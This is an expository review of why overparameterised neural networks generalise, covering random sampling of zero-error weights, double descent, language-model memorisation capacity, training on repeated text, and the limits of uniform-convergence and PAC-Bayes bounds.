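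Width may matter too, since the final version of Yang and colleagues' paper, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, reports a larger advantage in narrower networks. However, in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, doubling the hidden layer slightly improved random solutions in five cases out of six. None of these studies varies width and data together over a large enough range to separate the effect of one from the other.

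### Extreme width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove results for guess and check in matrix factorisation, where gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find low-rank solutions. Guess and check's performance on unseen entries falls to chance as the factors become wider, but becomes nearly perfect as the number of factors grows. They describe the width result as the first proof, for a standard case, that guess and check is worse than gradient descent.

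A two-by-two matrix shows what goes wrong as width grows. Let the matrix be the product of two random factors with inner width m, so that its entries are

Xᵢⱼ = (1/√m) [uᵢ₁v₁ⱼ + … + uᵢₘvₘⱼ],

where every u and v is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. When m = 1, each entry is a single product uᵢvⱼ, and therefore X₁₁X₂₂ = X₁₂X₂₁. If the known entries are X₁₁ = 1, X₁₂ = 2 and X₂₁ = 3, the missing one must be 6.

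At larger widths, the products X₁₁X₂₂ and X₁₂X₂₁ no longer have to be equal. Multiplying them together and expanding gives terms with four inner indices, and a term has a non-zero average only if all four match. There are m such terms, each with an average of 1/m², so the correlation between the two products is exactly 1/m, or 0.01 at width 100.

In the infinite-width limit, the missing entry no longer depends on the known ones. Each entry is a sum of many small random terms, so the four entries are jointly normal. Entries in the same row share their u's, but their v's are independent with mean zero, so the entries are uncorrelated. The same holds for columns, with u and v swapped. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so the missing entry has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the other three are. Guess and check still rejects every matrix that disagrees with the known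 entries, but this doesn't change the distribution of the missing one.

Depth has the opposite effect because multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction increasingly more than the others. With two-by-two Gaussian factors, the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values roughly doubles with each layer in the long run. Ten more layers multiply it by about 1,000, and the product is then very close to rank one. Three entries again determine the fourth, and the result is correct if the true matrix also has rank one. With factors of width 100, the ratio between the two largest singular values grows by only about 0.5 per cent per layer, so multiplying it by 1,000 takes about 1,400 layers.

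### Whether the theorems conflict

The narrow-teacher theorems guarantee that most zero-error weights generalise, while the matrix theorem of Alexander and colleagues shows that their performance on unseen data falls to chance. These results are compatible because the narrow-teacher theorems fix the width and require enough examples for it, whereas the matrix theorem fixes the data and lets the width grow without limit.

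The positive bounds become vacuous in that limit. Madhow and Wang's bound grows in proportion to m*L*mL/n. With m* = 10, L* = 3, L = 10 and three million examples, this expression is 10 per cent at width 1,000 and 100 per cent at width 10,000, before constants and logarithms. A matrix of fixed size also has a limited number of entries to observe, so the amount of data cannot keep growing with the width. The matrix theorem adds to the positive results by showing that when a bound worsens with width, a loose proof is not always the cause.

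It does not follow that guess and check falls to chance in wide image classifiers. In the matrix limit, no entry resembles any other. By contrast, similar photographs activate many of the same units in a ReLU network, which keeps the network's outputs on them correlated at any width. For one infinitely wide hidden layer with normally distributed weights and no biases, the correlation between the outputs for two inputs at angle θ is

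[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

In a random, infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the correlation between the outputs for two inputs is 0.995 when the inputs are 6 degrees apart and 0.61 when they are 60 degrees apart. If such a network labels a training example correctly, it gives the same label to an input 6 degrees away with probability 97 per cent, and to one 60 degrees away with probability 71 per cent. Randomly sampled networks that fit the training data can therefore generalise even at infinite width when similar inputs tend to share labels. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that the performance of guess and check changed little as their networks widened.

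### An experiment for networks of practical size

An experiment to decide between the volume hypothesis and implicit bias would use real-valued weights and a standard image classifier, and would vary the width and the number of training examples independently. At each setting, researchers would sample weights with zero training error in proportion to their volume, without grouping networks by loss, and divide their average test error by that of well-tuned gradient descent. If this ratio approached 1 as data were added, even at large widths, the volume hypothesis would explain most of the result. A ratio that stayed well above 1, or rose with width, would favour implicit bias.

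The main obstacle is sampling such weights. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, partly address this by estimating a trained network's local volume, the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in the surrounding region where the network behaves in much the same way. Networks that were also trained on extra examples with wrong labels, and so generalised badly, had smaller local volumes. Scherlis and Belrose call this broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis but say that confirming or refuting any specific version needs more research. One reason for caution is that a local volume covers only one region, and many small regions of bad solutions could have more total volume than a few large regions of good ones.

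They also propose estimating the probability that gradient descent produces a behaviour by measuring the region of starting weights that leads to it. Comparing that probability with the behaviour's share of the zero-error volume would directly measure the bias of training. If a group of solutions filled 1 per cent of that volume but 90 per cent of training runs ended there, gradient descent would be 90 times as likely as random sampling to find it.

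The total zero-error volume could provide another test. Scherlis and Belrose point out that thermodynamic integration, a method from physics, can compute a volume from a series of runs of gradient descent with added noise. Each new example multiplies the zero-error volume, on average, by the accuracy of guess and check, so the fall in volume gives a lower limit on that accuracy. Suppose that adding 1,000 photographs to a large training set reduced the natural logarithm of the volume by 51. Since 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ is about e⁻⁵¹, guess and check would have an accuracy of at least about 95 per cent, apart from sampling error. If the logarithm fell by 288, the lower limit would be only about 75 per cent. A few photographs that nearly all the solutions get wrong can account for much of such a fall, so it would not refute the hypothesis. Researchers would still have to sample the networks and test them.

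## What happens to test error as networks are widened

Sampling zero-error weights at random works only on tiny problems, but researchers can easily train networks of several widths in the usual way and compare their test errors. In most experiments, test error eventually falls as networks are widened beyond the point where they can fit all their training data. It should rise if the number of parameters set the limit on generalisation.

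### Falling error after a perfect fit

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on 50,000 MNIST digits and 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, all shrunk to 100 pixels. They used stochastic gradient descent with no weight decay or other penalty. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as they widened the network further, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples.

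Each hidden unit in these networks has 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, so the network with 32 units had only 3,520 weights for 50,000 digits. The networks became overparameterised at about 455 units. A network can evidently fit its data perfectly with far fewer weights than examples when the labels follow a learnable pattern. The 32-unit network could not have fitted random labels perfectly, because 3,520 weights of 32 bits hold about 113,000 bits, and 50,000 random choices among ten digits take about 166,000.

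Test error may keep falling because wider networks can get closer to the true labels. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a very narrow network on all the data, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced every label with that network's prediction. The narrow network matched the new labels exactly, so extra units could not improve the best possible match. With 2,000 training examples, test error still fell as the networks widened beyond the size at which training error reached zero. It also fell when the researchers randomised 5 per cent of the labels.

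They concluded that training must favour solutions that are simple in some other sense, perhaps those with a small norm. They also wrote that the vast majority of a large network's zero-error solutions would overfit badly, which contradicts the volume hypothesis, but they did not test this by sampling solutions.

### A peak where the network can only just fit

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues looked more closely at widths around the smallest one that fits the training data perfectly, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, using squared error. As the width grew, test error followed a double descent curve like the one in linear regression.

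Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, ten times the number of examples, because the network has to match ten output numbers for each digit. With 784 pixels, each hidden unit adds 795 parameters, so the peak was at a width of about 50. The peak was narrow, and Belkin and colleagues warn that an experiment that misses it can give the impression that larger networks are always better.

Their training procedure could have exaggerated the peak. Below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, because narrow networks were hard to train reliably. Above it, they started from random weights. The peak was still there when they used random starting weights at every width, though the results were noisier.

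They propose that test error falls a second time because wider networks have more solutions with zero training error, including smoother ones. They illustrate this by fitting ten points on a line with networks whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values. The smallest output weights that fit the points had a norm, adjusted for width, of about 695 with 40 hidden units and 159 with 4,000, and the wider network's curve was visibly smoother.

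In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with larger networks. They varied the number of channels in ResNet-18 and in a five-layer convolutional network, and the width of a transformer, the architecture used for most language models. They trained the ResNets for 4,000 passes through the data, far longer than usual. To make noisy data sets, they gave a chosen share of the training examples a random wrong label.

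| Network | Data | Wrong labels added | Test error near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | none | plateau |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 5–20% | peak |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | none | peak |
| Five-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 10–20% | peak |
| Five-layer convolutional | CIFAR-100 | none | peak |
| Transformer | 160,000 German–English sentence pairs | none | peak |

Wrong labels make the peak higher, but the table shows that the peak can occur without them. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it depends on how badly the labels suit the network. If the wrong labels came from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to discover, the data would contain no noise, yet training would go as it does with random errors. Sorting photographs into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 may be hard enough to have a similar effect.

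*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a smaller-scale replication, also found that the peak depends on the task. On MNIST, a fully connected network first fitted all its training digits at width 32, with 2.8 parameters per example. Its test accuracy then rose from 95.4 per cent to 96.9 per cent at 93 parameters per example. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network's test error was highest near the threshold and fell steadily beyond it.

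### What moves or removes the peak

Test error peaks near the network size at which training first reaches a near-perfect fit, and that size varies with the data and the training procedure. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it gets close to zero training error. They expect the peak when that number is close to n, the number of training examples. Adding wrong labels or randomly cropping the photographs makes the training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards wider networks.

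Adding data also moves the peak in test error, so it can sometimes make a network worse. For some sizes of transformer, training on 18,000 translation examples gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000, because the larger set moved the peak to those sizes.

Longer training raises the effective complexity too. When some labels in the data were wrong, the test error of a large ResNet fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again as training continued. Early stopping usually removes the peak because training ends before the network reaches a perfect fit. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where a peak appeared even with the best stopping time.

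Their hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands, because it does not specify how wide the critical range around n should be. It does predict that the peak moves when the labels change. VC dimension, an older measure of capacity, cannot predict this because it does not depend on the labels.

Regularisation can remove the peak in test error. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that, in some linear regression problems whose inputs have equal variance in every direction, test error never rises with model size if the penalty on squared weights is optimal for each size. They saw a similar benefit in neural networks. In *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026), the peak emerged as the penalty weakened.

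The second fall in test error does not always last. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) reports a final rise in test loss at large widths, in one case with only 20 per cent of labels wrong. It finds that an intermediate width is best when there is enough label noise relative to the number of examples. More data weakened the final rise, but a penalty on squared weights strengthened it. The penalty's effect need not contradict the theorem on regularisation, which covers linear regression with a penalty tuned separately for each size.

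Training settings can also make test error rise again at large widths. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), the test error of networks with one hidden layer and 784 inputs fell between widths of about 50 and 1,000, then rose again. The widest networks still reached zero training error but had very large test errors, which longer training reduced only slowly. Retraining with a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 passes lowered the test error and removed the rise at large widths. So, depending on its settings, gradient descent can train the same wide network to zero training error with either low or high test error.

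### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in decision trees, boosting and linear regression. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that test error falls a second time in these cases because the experiments increase one kind of complexity and then switch to another.

Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average label in each. The original experiment added leaves to a single tree until it reached the maximum of one leaf per example, then added parameters by averaging the predictions of several full-sized trees. The horizontal axis counted total leaves throughout, although extra leaves help a tree fit its training data, while extra trees average out the noise it has fitted. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately on 10,000 MNIST digits.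 Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees gave the traditional curve with at most one minimum, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves each only lowered the error. They could move or remove the peak in test error by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier.

In linear regression the switch is hard to see because the experimenter only ever adds features. Up to p = n, each new feature adds a weight to fit. Curth and colleagues prove that, beyond p = n, the minimum-norm solution is the same as compressing the p features into n combinations without using the labels, then fitting n weights. Extra features improve the combinations without increasing the number of weights fitted to the labels.

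They also propose a single measure for all these methods. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the n training labels, with weights s₁, …, sₙ that depend on the input. The effective number of parameters on new inputs is

n × average of (s₁² + … + sₙ²).

If a method averages the labels of the k nearest training examples, each weight is 1/k and the measure is n/k. It is 10,000 for one neighbour and 100 for a hundred neighbours, if n = 10,000. For the linear regression with equal variances and n = 100, the variance formulas give these values:

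| Actual parameters p | Effective parameters on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 11 |

By this measure, the model with 1,000 parameters is the simplest of the five. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against effective parameters, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

The measure is limited as an explanation. The sum of squared weights is exactly the factor by which noise in the training labels feeds into a prediction, so saying that the effective number of parameters falls beyond the threshold is close to saying that the variance falls. The measure also leaves out bias. In the linear example, the models with 50 and 200 parameters have almost the same effective number, but their expected errors are 1.02 and 3.5.

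Curth and colleagues leave open whether their argument applies to deep networks. It covers networks that train only their output weights, since these are linear regressions on random features. It should also nearly cover the extremely wide networks in the convergence theorems, whose hidden weights hardly move. For ordinary networks, *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured effective parameters on CIFAR-10. The number used on training inputs rose steadily with network size, while the number used on test inputs fell past the threshold. The measure can therefore be applied to trained networks, but nobody has identified two kinds of complexity in them corresponding to leaves and trees.

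### Whether language models are overparameterised

If each token of training text counts as an example, a language model is overparameterised when it has less than one training token per parameter. Most language models have far more. The usual ratio, known as the Chinchilla rule, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use a much higher ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio in such cases at about 2,000. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter.

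The Chinchilla rule comes from a formula for the loss on new text, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe. In the notation used here it is

loss = E + A/p^α + B/n^β,

where A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters and the third the cost of having too little text. E is the loss that remains however large both become, because the words so far rarely determine the next one. Kim and colleagues' estimates of this floor are around 1.9 nats per token for their data. Even a perfect model would then give the actual next token a probability of only about 15 per cent, taking a geometric average.

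A model can go below the floor on its training text only by memorising it. This is possible in principle, since long passages are nearly all different and a large enough network can learn any continuation for each. It is unlikely in a single pass over the text, because the model is adjusted only slightly on each passage before moving on to trillions of others. As in Cao and Gu's proof, each passage is still new to the model when it is used for training, so the average training loss during the pass cannot be much lower than the test loss.

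This may be why double descent rarely appears in studies of language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) attributes its absence from the main scaling studies to methods such as early stopping. Models trained on one pass over the data are also far from the threshold where a peak in test error would occur.

With so many tokens per parameter, even a bound based on counting functions starts to be useful. If tokens were independent and each of Llama 3's parameters had 8 bits, this finite-class bound would limit the gap between training and test error in predicting the next token to about 4 percentage points. Tokens in a document are not independent, so this is not a guarantee, but it shows how different Llama 3 is from an image classifier with 35 parameters per photograph.

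### How much a language model can memorise

Parameters and tokens are different units, so comparing them in bits is more informative. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits a model can store by training it on random text, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. They drew each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits and each 64-token sequence contains 704.

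A trained model gives the sequences it has memorised a high probability, so they can be encoded in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount memorised. This amount rose as the researchers added more sequences, then levelled off. They took the highest value as the model's capacity. Across models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences.

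Each of these parameters had 16 bits, most of which were not used for storage. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The memorisation theorems describe networks that pack labels into weights far more densely, but gradient descent does not seem to find them. The measured capacity also depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own family of transformers.

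On real text, Morris and colleagues separated memorisation from general knowledge of language by comparing each model with a stronger reference model and counting only savings beyond the reference's as memorisation. With small training sets, models memorised as much as they could. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and dropped quickly once it exceeded that capacity. This is double descent with the amount of data on the horizontal axis instead of width.

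Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that has run out of capacity must store patterns shared by many passages, and that these patterns help it on new text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Llama 3 model could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of its training tokens, so its training data would far exceed its capacity.

The explanation is incomplete for image classifiers, which generalise even with far more capacity than they need to memorise their training labels. The labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs contain at most 166,000 bits. If 3.6 bits per parameter applied to Zhang and colleagues' network with three hidden layers, it could store 6.2 million bits, about 38 times as many. The network could have memorised the labels without learning patterns that the photographs share, but it still did far better than guessing on new photographs.

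### Large models on scarce text

Language models become overparameterised when text is scarce and developers repeat it. Kim and colleagues expect text shortages to become common, since training computation grows about fourfold each year and the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens and trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the largest had seven parameters per token.

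With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes raised the test loss. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. When they tuned weight decay as well, the loss fell steadily with size:

| Parameters | Passes | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
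| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

The best penalty for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Extrapolating from the four model sizes, Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best unregularised model. Without extrapolation, the regularised model with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard method would with about twice the data. These results agree with the theorem on tuned penalties in linear regression, but the experiments vary the total number of parameters, not width alone.

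Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. Kim and colleagues estimate that a large enough group of models with 300 million parameters each would reach 3.27, lower than a single model of any size could reach. The models that worked best in such a group were trained for more passes and with less weight decay than the best single model, so each overfitted more on its own. Averaging removes much of the noise that individual models fitted, as it does for trees. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that averaging reduces the damage late in training and lets training usefully continue for more passes.

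Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes to find out how the damage from repetition depends on size. An earlier study by Muennighoff and others, which *q0* (2026) cites, had found repeated text nearly as valuable as new text for up to about four passes. Its formula allows for diminishing returns but not for a rising loss. Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula, which in its simplest form is

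P × (number of repeats) × p/n,

where n counts distinct tokens and P is a constant. More detailed fits suggest that the damage grows faster than in proportion to both the repeats and the ratio p/n. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent.

For a fixed number of repeats, this formula gives a single U-shaped curve as p grows, with no second fall. But someone with a fixed amount of computation can afford fewer passes with a larger model, and Lovelace and colleagues found that this was the better choice. With 500 million distinct tokens and their largest budget, they trained the model that each formula recommended:

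| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The best model had more than four parameters per distinct token, but it had little opportunity to memorise the tokens in only three passes over the data.

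Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small specialised set, is routinely overparameterised. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on just 200 long worked solutions. Even if each solution were 10,000 tokens long, there would be only one token for every 3,500 parameters. For the same number of training steps, many passes over a small set could work better than one pass over a larger one. Such a model starts with most of its knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about how a network that starts from random weights would generalise.

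### Which views the measurements favour

The measurements are strong evidence against measuring an image classifier's capacity by its number of parameters, but they don't rule out other measures. A measure based on the size of the weights fits the second fall in test error in networks that train only their output weights, where the norm falls as the network widens. For language models trained on one pass, even the number of parameters is small compared with the amount of data, so none of the five views is needed to explain why training and test loss stay close.

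These results give the most support to the view that gradient descent selects good solutions. The theorems for guess and check require that a teacher network exists, and their bounds get worse with width. Neyshabur and colleagues' experiment with relabelled data met this requirement, with a teacher of 4 or 16 units, but the measured error fell as width increased. Peleg and Hein's randomly sampled networks stayed about equally accurate as they widened, while networks trained by gradient descent improved. So the benefit of extra width seems to come from training. The very wide networks that generalised only after a change of learning rate are further evidence for this. The volume hypothesis could still explain why networks of any given width do much better than guessing.

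Double descent also partly supports the view that fitting noise can be harmless. Noise does the most damage near the threshold and usually less beyond it, but the final rise in test error with noisy labels shows that extra width does not always make fitting noise harmless.

The evidence that larger networks have shorter descriptions is indirect. Wilson interprets the second fall in test error as a sign that larger networks are more compressible, even though they fit the training data equally well, and notes that PAC-Bayes bounds can follow the test error curve. Falling test error alone cannot confirm this interpretation, because error can fall without a network's description getting shorter. To test it, researchers would have to compress networks of each width with the same method and check whether the compressed size falls along with test error.

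## Whether a generalisation bound can explain the result

A bound can be valid without explaining why a network generalises. To explain it, the bound should also be non-vacuous. It should rise and fall with the actual error as the network's width or the amount of data changes, and it should be much lower for a network trained on true labels than for one trained on random labels.

VC bounds fail all three tests. The spectral margin bound is vacuous for networks of ordinary size, and Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bounds for MNIST rise slowly with width. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) also require a bound to apply to the network exactly as trained, not to a compressed or randomised version. They find no bound that meets all their requirements.

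Passing all three tests is not enough either. The error rate on held-out examples passes them, but Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that it depends on every detail of the weights and the data. It measures how well a network generalises but doesn't explain why.

### Bounds that rise with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with layers of 1,024 units on MNIST samples of different sizes. They stopped each run when the network classified 99 per cent of its training digits with a margin of at least 10. When each training step used one example, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the spectral margin bound and a similar bound rose at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of almost 5 or more.

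These bounds contain a factor of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, but the product of the spectral norms grew about as fast as n, so the bounds grew with n too. They behaved better with larger batches. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, not just the choice of norm, and constructed an example to show how uniform convergence can fail.

### A classifier with its own bad data set

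Each input in the example has one signal coordinate and D noise coordinates. The signal is 2y/√n, where the label y is +1 or −1. The noise coordinates are independent normal draws with variance 32/D, so their squares add up to about 32. A linear classifier starts with its weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds yᵢxᵢ to the weights for every training example. Its signal weight becomes 2√n, and its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label.

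With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label is roughly the total below. The prediction is correct if the total is positive.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

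The noise in a new input is almost perpendicular to the noise in the training inputs, so it barely affects the output. The classifier gets only about one new input in 25,000 wrong. But if we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set and keep the signals and labels, the same classifier gets every altered example wrong.

Normal noise is symmetric, so the reversed data set is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude samples with a total probability of δ, but it must hold for every function on all the others. With δ = 0.05, the excluded samples and their reversals have a total probability of at most 0.1, so with a probability of at least 90 per cent, the bound must hold on both a sample and its reversal. For almost any such sample, the classifier learned from it has a test error near zero but an error of 100 per cent on the reversal. The bound on the difference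 between the two errors must therefore be close to 100 per cent, which is too large to explain why the classifier generalises.

Choosing a smaller class of functions does not help, because the argument relies only on the functions that this algorithm learns from typical samples, all of which predict well.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. They trained it to identify which of two spheres a point lay on, where the spheres had radii of 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a data set as probable as the original. The network misclassified the whole new set, even when trained on about 65,000 points. They conjecture that trained deep networks are simple on a large scale, with tiny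 irregularities around the training points that rarely affect new inputs.

The example does not contradict the classical theorem that learning requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about learning problems as a whole, while the puzzle concerns one algorithm on one data source.

### Bounds that escape the objection

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. To guarantee good predictions, a bound only has to rule out functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. The PAC bound for a finite class is already one-sided in this way, because it covers only functions with zero training error.

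Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, apply this idea to a noisy linear regression in which the minimum-norm solution approaches the lowest possible error. Two-sided uniform convergence cannot prove that result for any set of functions, but uniform convergence over functions with zero training error and limited norm can. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends this to general high-dimensional linear regression with normally distributed data.

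However, a limit on the norm would not fix the bound in Nagarajan and Kolter's own example. If we delete the classifier's signal weight, its norm falls from about 6√n to 5.7√n. It still fits every training example comfortably, with a total of about 32 instead of 36, but it does no better than chance on new inputs. Any norm limit that admits the good classifier therefore also admits a useless one with zero training error. A one-sided bound over only the functions that the algorithm learns would be small, but to prove that, we would already need to know that those functions predict well.

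Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the trained function. If h is the trained function and g the substitute, the generalisation gap of h is the sum of three differences:

- test error of h minus test error of g;
- test error of g minus training error of g;
- training error of g minus training error of h.

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle difference. In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier is wrong only on the opposite of a training input (every bit flipped), and only if that opposite is not in the training set. The opposites of the training inputs form a bad data set. The substitute discards some bits of each training input and redraws them at random for every prediction, so it is rarely wrong on those opposites. With 1,000 examples of 40 bits each, discarding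 20 bits gives a bound of about 0.7 per cent on the expected gap of the original classifier.

For minimum-norm regression, their substitute is the solution the same method would find if the labels had no noise. Its gap between training and test error is small when the inputs meet Bartlett and colleagues' conditions for benign overfitting. The effect of the noise needs a separate argument, so this defence uses uniform convergence for only part of the explanation.

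Other bounds avoid uniform convergence. Cao and Gu's bound averages the errors that a network makes on examples it has not yet trained on. Stability bounds limit how much one training example can change the result. Litman and Guo estimate the progress on new data at each step by treating every example in a batch as a test for the others. But Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds become nearly vacuous in these examples, as uniform convergence bounds do, though their theorem does not cover training with an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

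### Large comparisons of complexity measures

Most bounds are too loose for their values to be informative, but they might still correctly rank networks by how well they generalise. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested the rankings given by more than 40 complexity measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings: width, depth, batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They trained a convolutional network for each of the 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, to about the same training loss. Including repeats and a second data set of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

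They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the generalisation gap. A score of 1 means that the measure ranks the networks in the same order as their gaps, and −1 means that it ranks them in the reverse order. They compared networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the scores over all seven settings so that no single setting would dominate.

| Measure | Changing width | Changing depth | Average over seven settings |
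|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.17 | −0.91 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.24 | −0.91 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.17 | 0.53 | −0.34 |
| Path norm | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | −0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| True gap with random noise added | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The path norm is based on the products of the weights along every path from input to output. The sharpness measure depends on the smallest change, relative to the size of each weight, that spoils the fit. On average, the sharpness measure did slightly better than the true gap with added noise that had a standard deviation of two percentage points.

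The spectral bound ranked networks backwards for all seven settings. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had found that its product of norms tracked the generalisation gap well when they compared true and random labels, so success on that test is weak evidence of how a measure responds to width or depth. Jiang and colleagues suggest the bound failed partly because more dropout usually reduces the gap but also seems to increase the norms.

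Dziugaite and colleagues object that an average can hide complete failures. A theory of generalisation should hold in all the conditions it claims to cover, so they scored each measure by its worst result. They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset, making about 1.6 million comparisons between pairs of networks that differed in one setting, with ten training runs for each network. Every measure predicted the wrong direction in every run for at least one pair of settings.

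Most measures correctly decreased as the training set grew. The exceptions included some based on Frobenius norms, which sometimes increased, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. The effects of depth and width on generalisation were much harder to predict, although a few PAC-Bayes measures did well in many cases.

The width results need cautious interpretation because they rest on only 328 of the 4,000 pairs of settings that differed only in width. The researchers removed the rest because the change in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise. The networks were already so overparameterised that widening them usually made little difference. A bound that stayed level as width grew would have been about right for most of the 4,000 pairs, but it would get no credit in a test of rankings. The worst-case score is also severe, since one bad pair of settings is enough to fail a measure that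 works almost everywhere else.

Even a reliable ranking would not show that a measure causes good generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier whose norm predicts its error. Doubling all the weights after training doubles the norm but changes no predictions. The norm reflects how training and the data interacted, so it can predict the error under ordinary training without causing it.

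### Why no bound is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that some of these failures are unavoidable. It calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every data source. The paper mainly considers bounds that depend only on the training data, the class of functions and the function that training returned.

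Suppose a class of functions can label V inputs in every possible way, new examples are equally likely to be any of the V inputs, and the training set consists of V/2 random draws from them. We see the training set and a function h that fits it. If h is the true rule and the learner returns h whenever h fits the training set, the test error is zero. If the true labels were instead chosen by coin toss and the learner picked h at random from the functions that fit, h gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so the test error averages at least 25 per cent.

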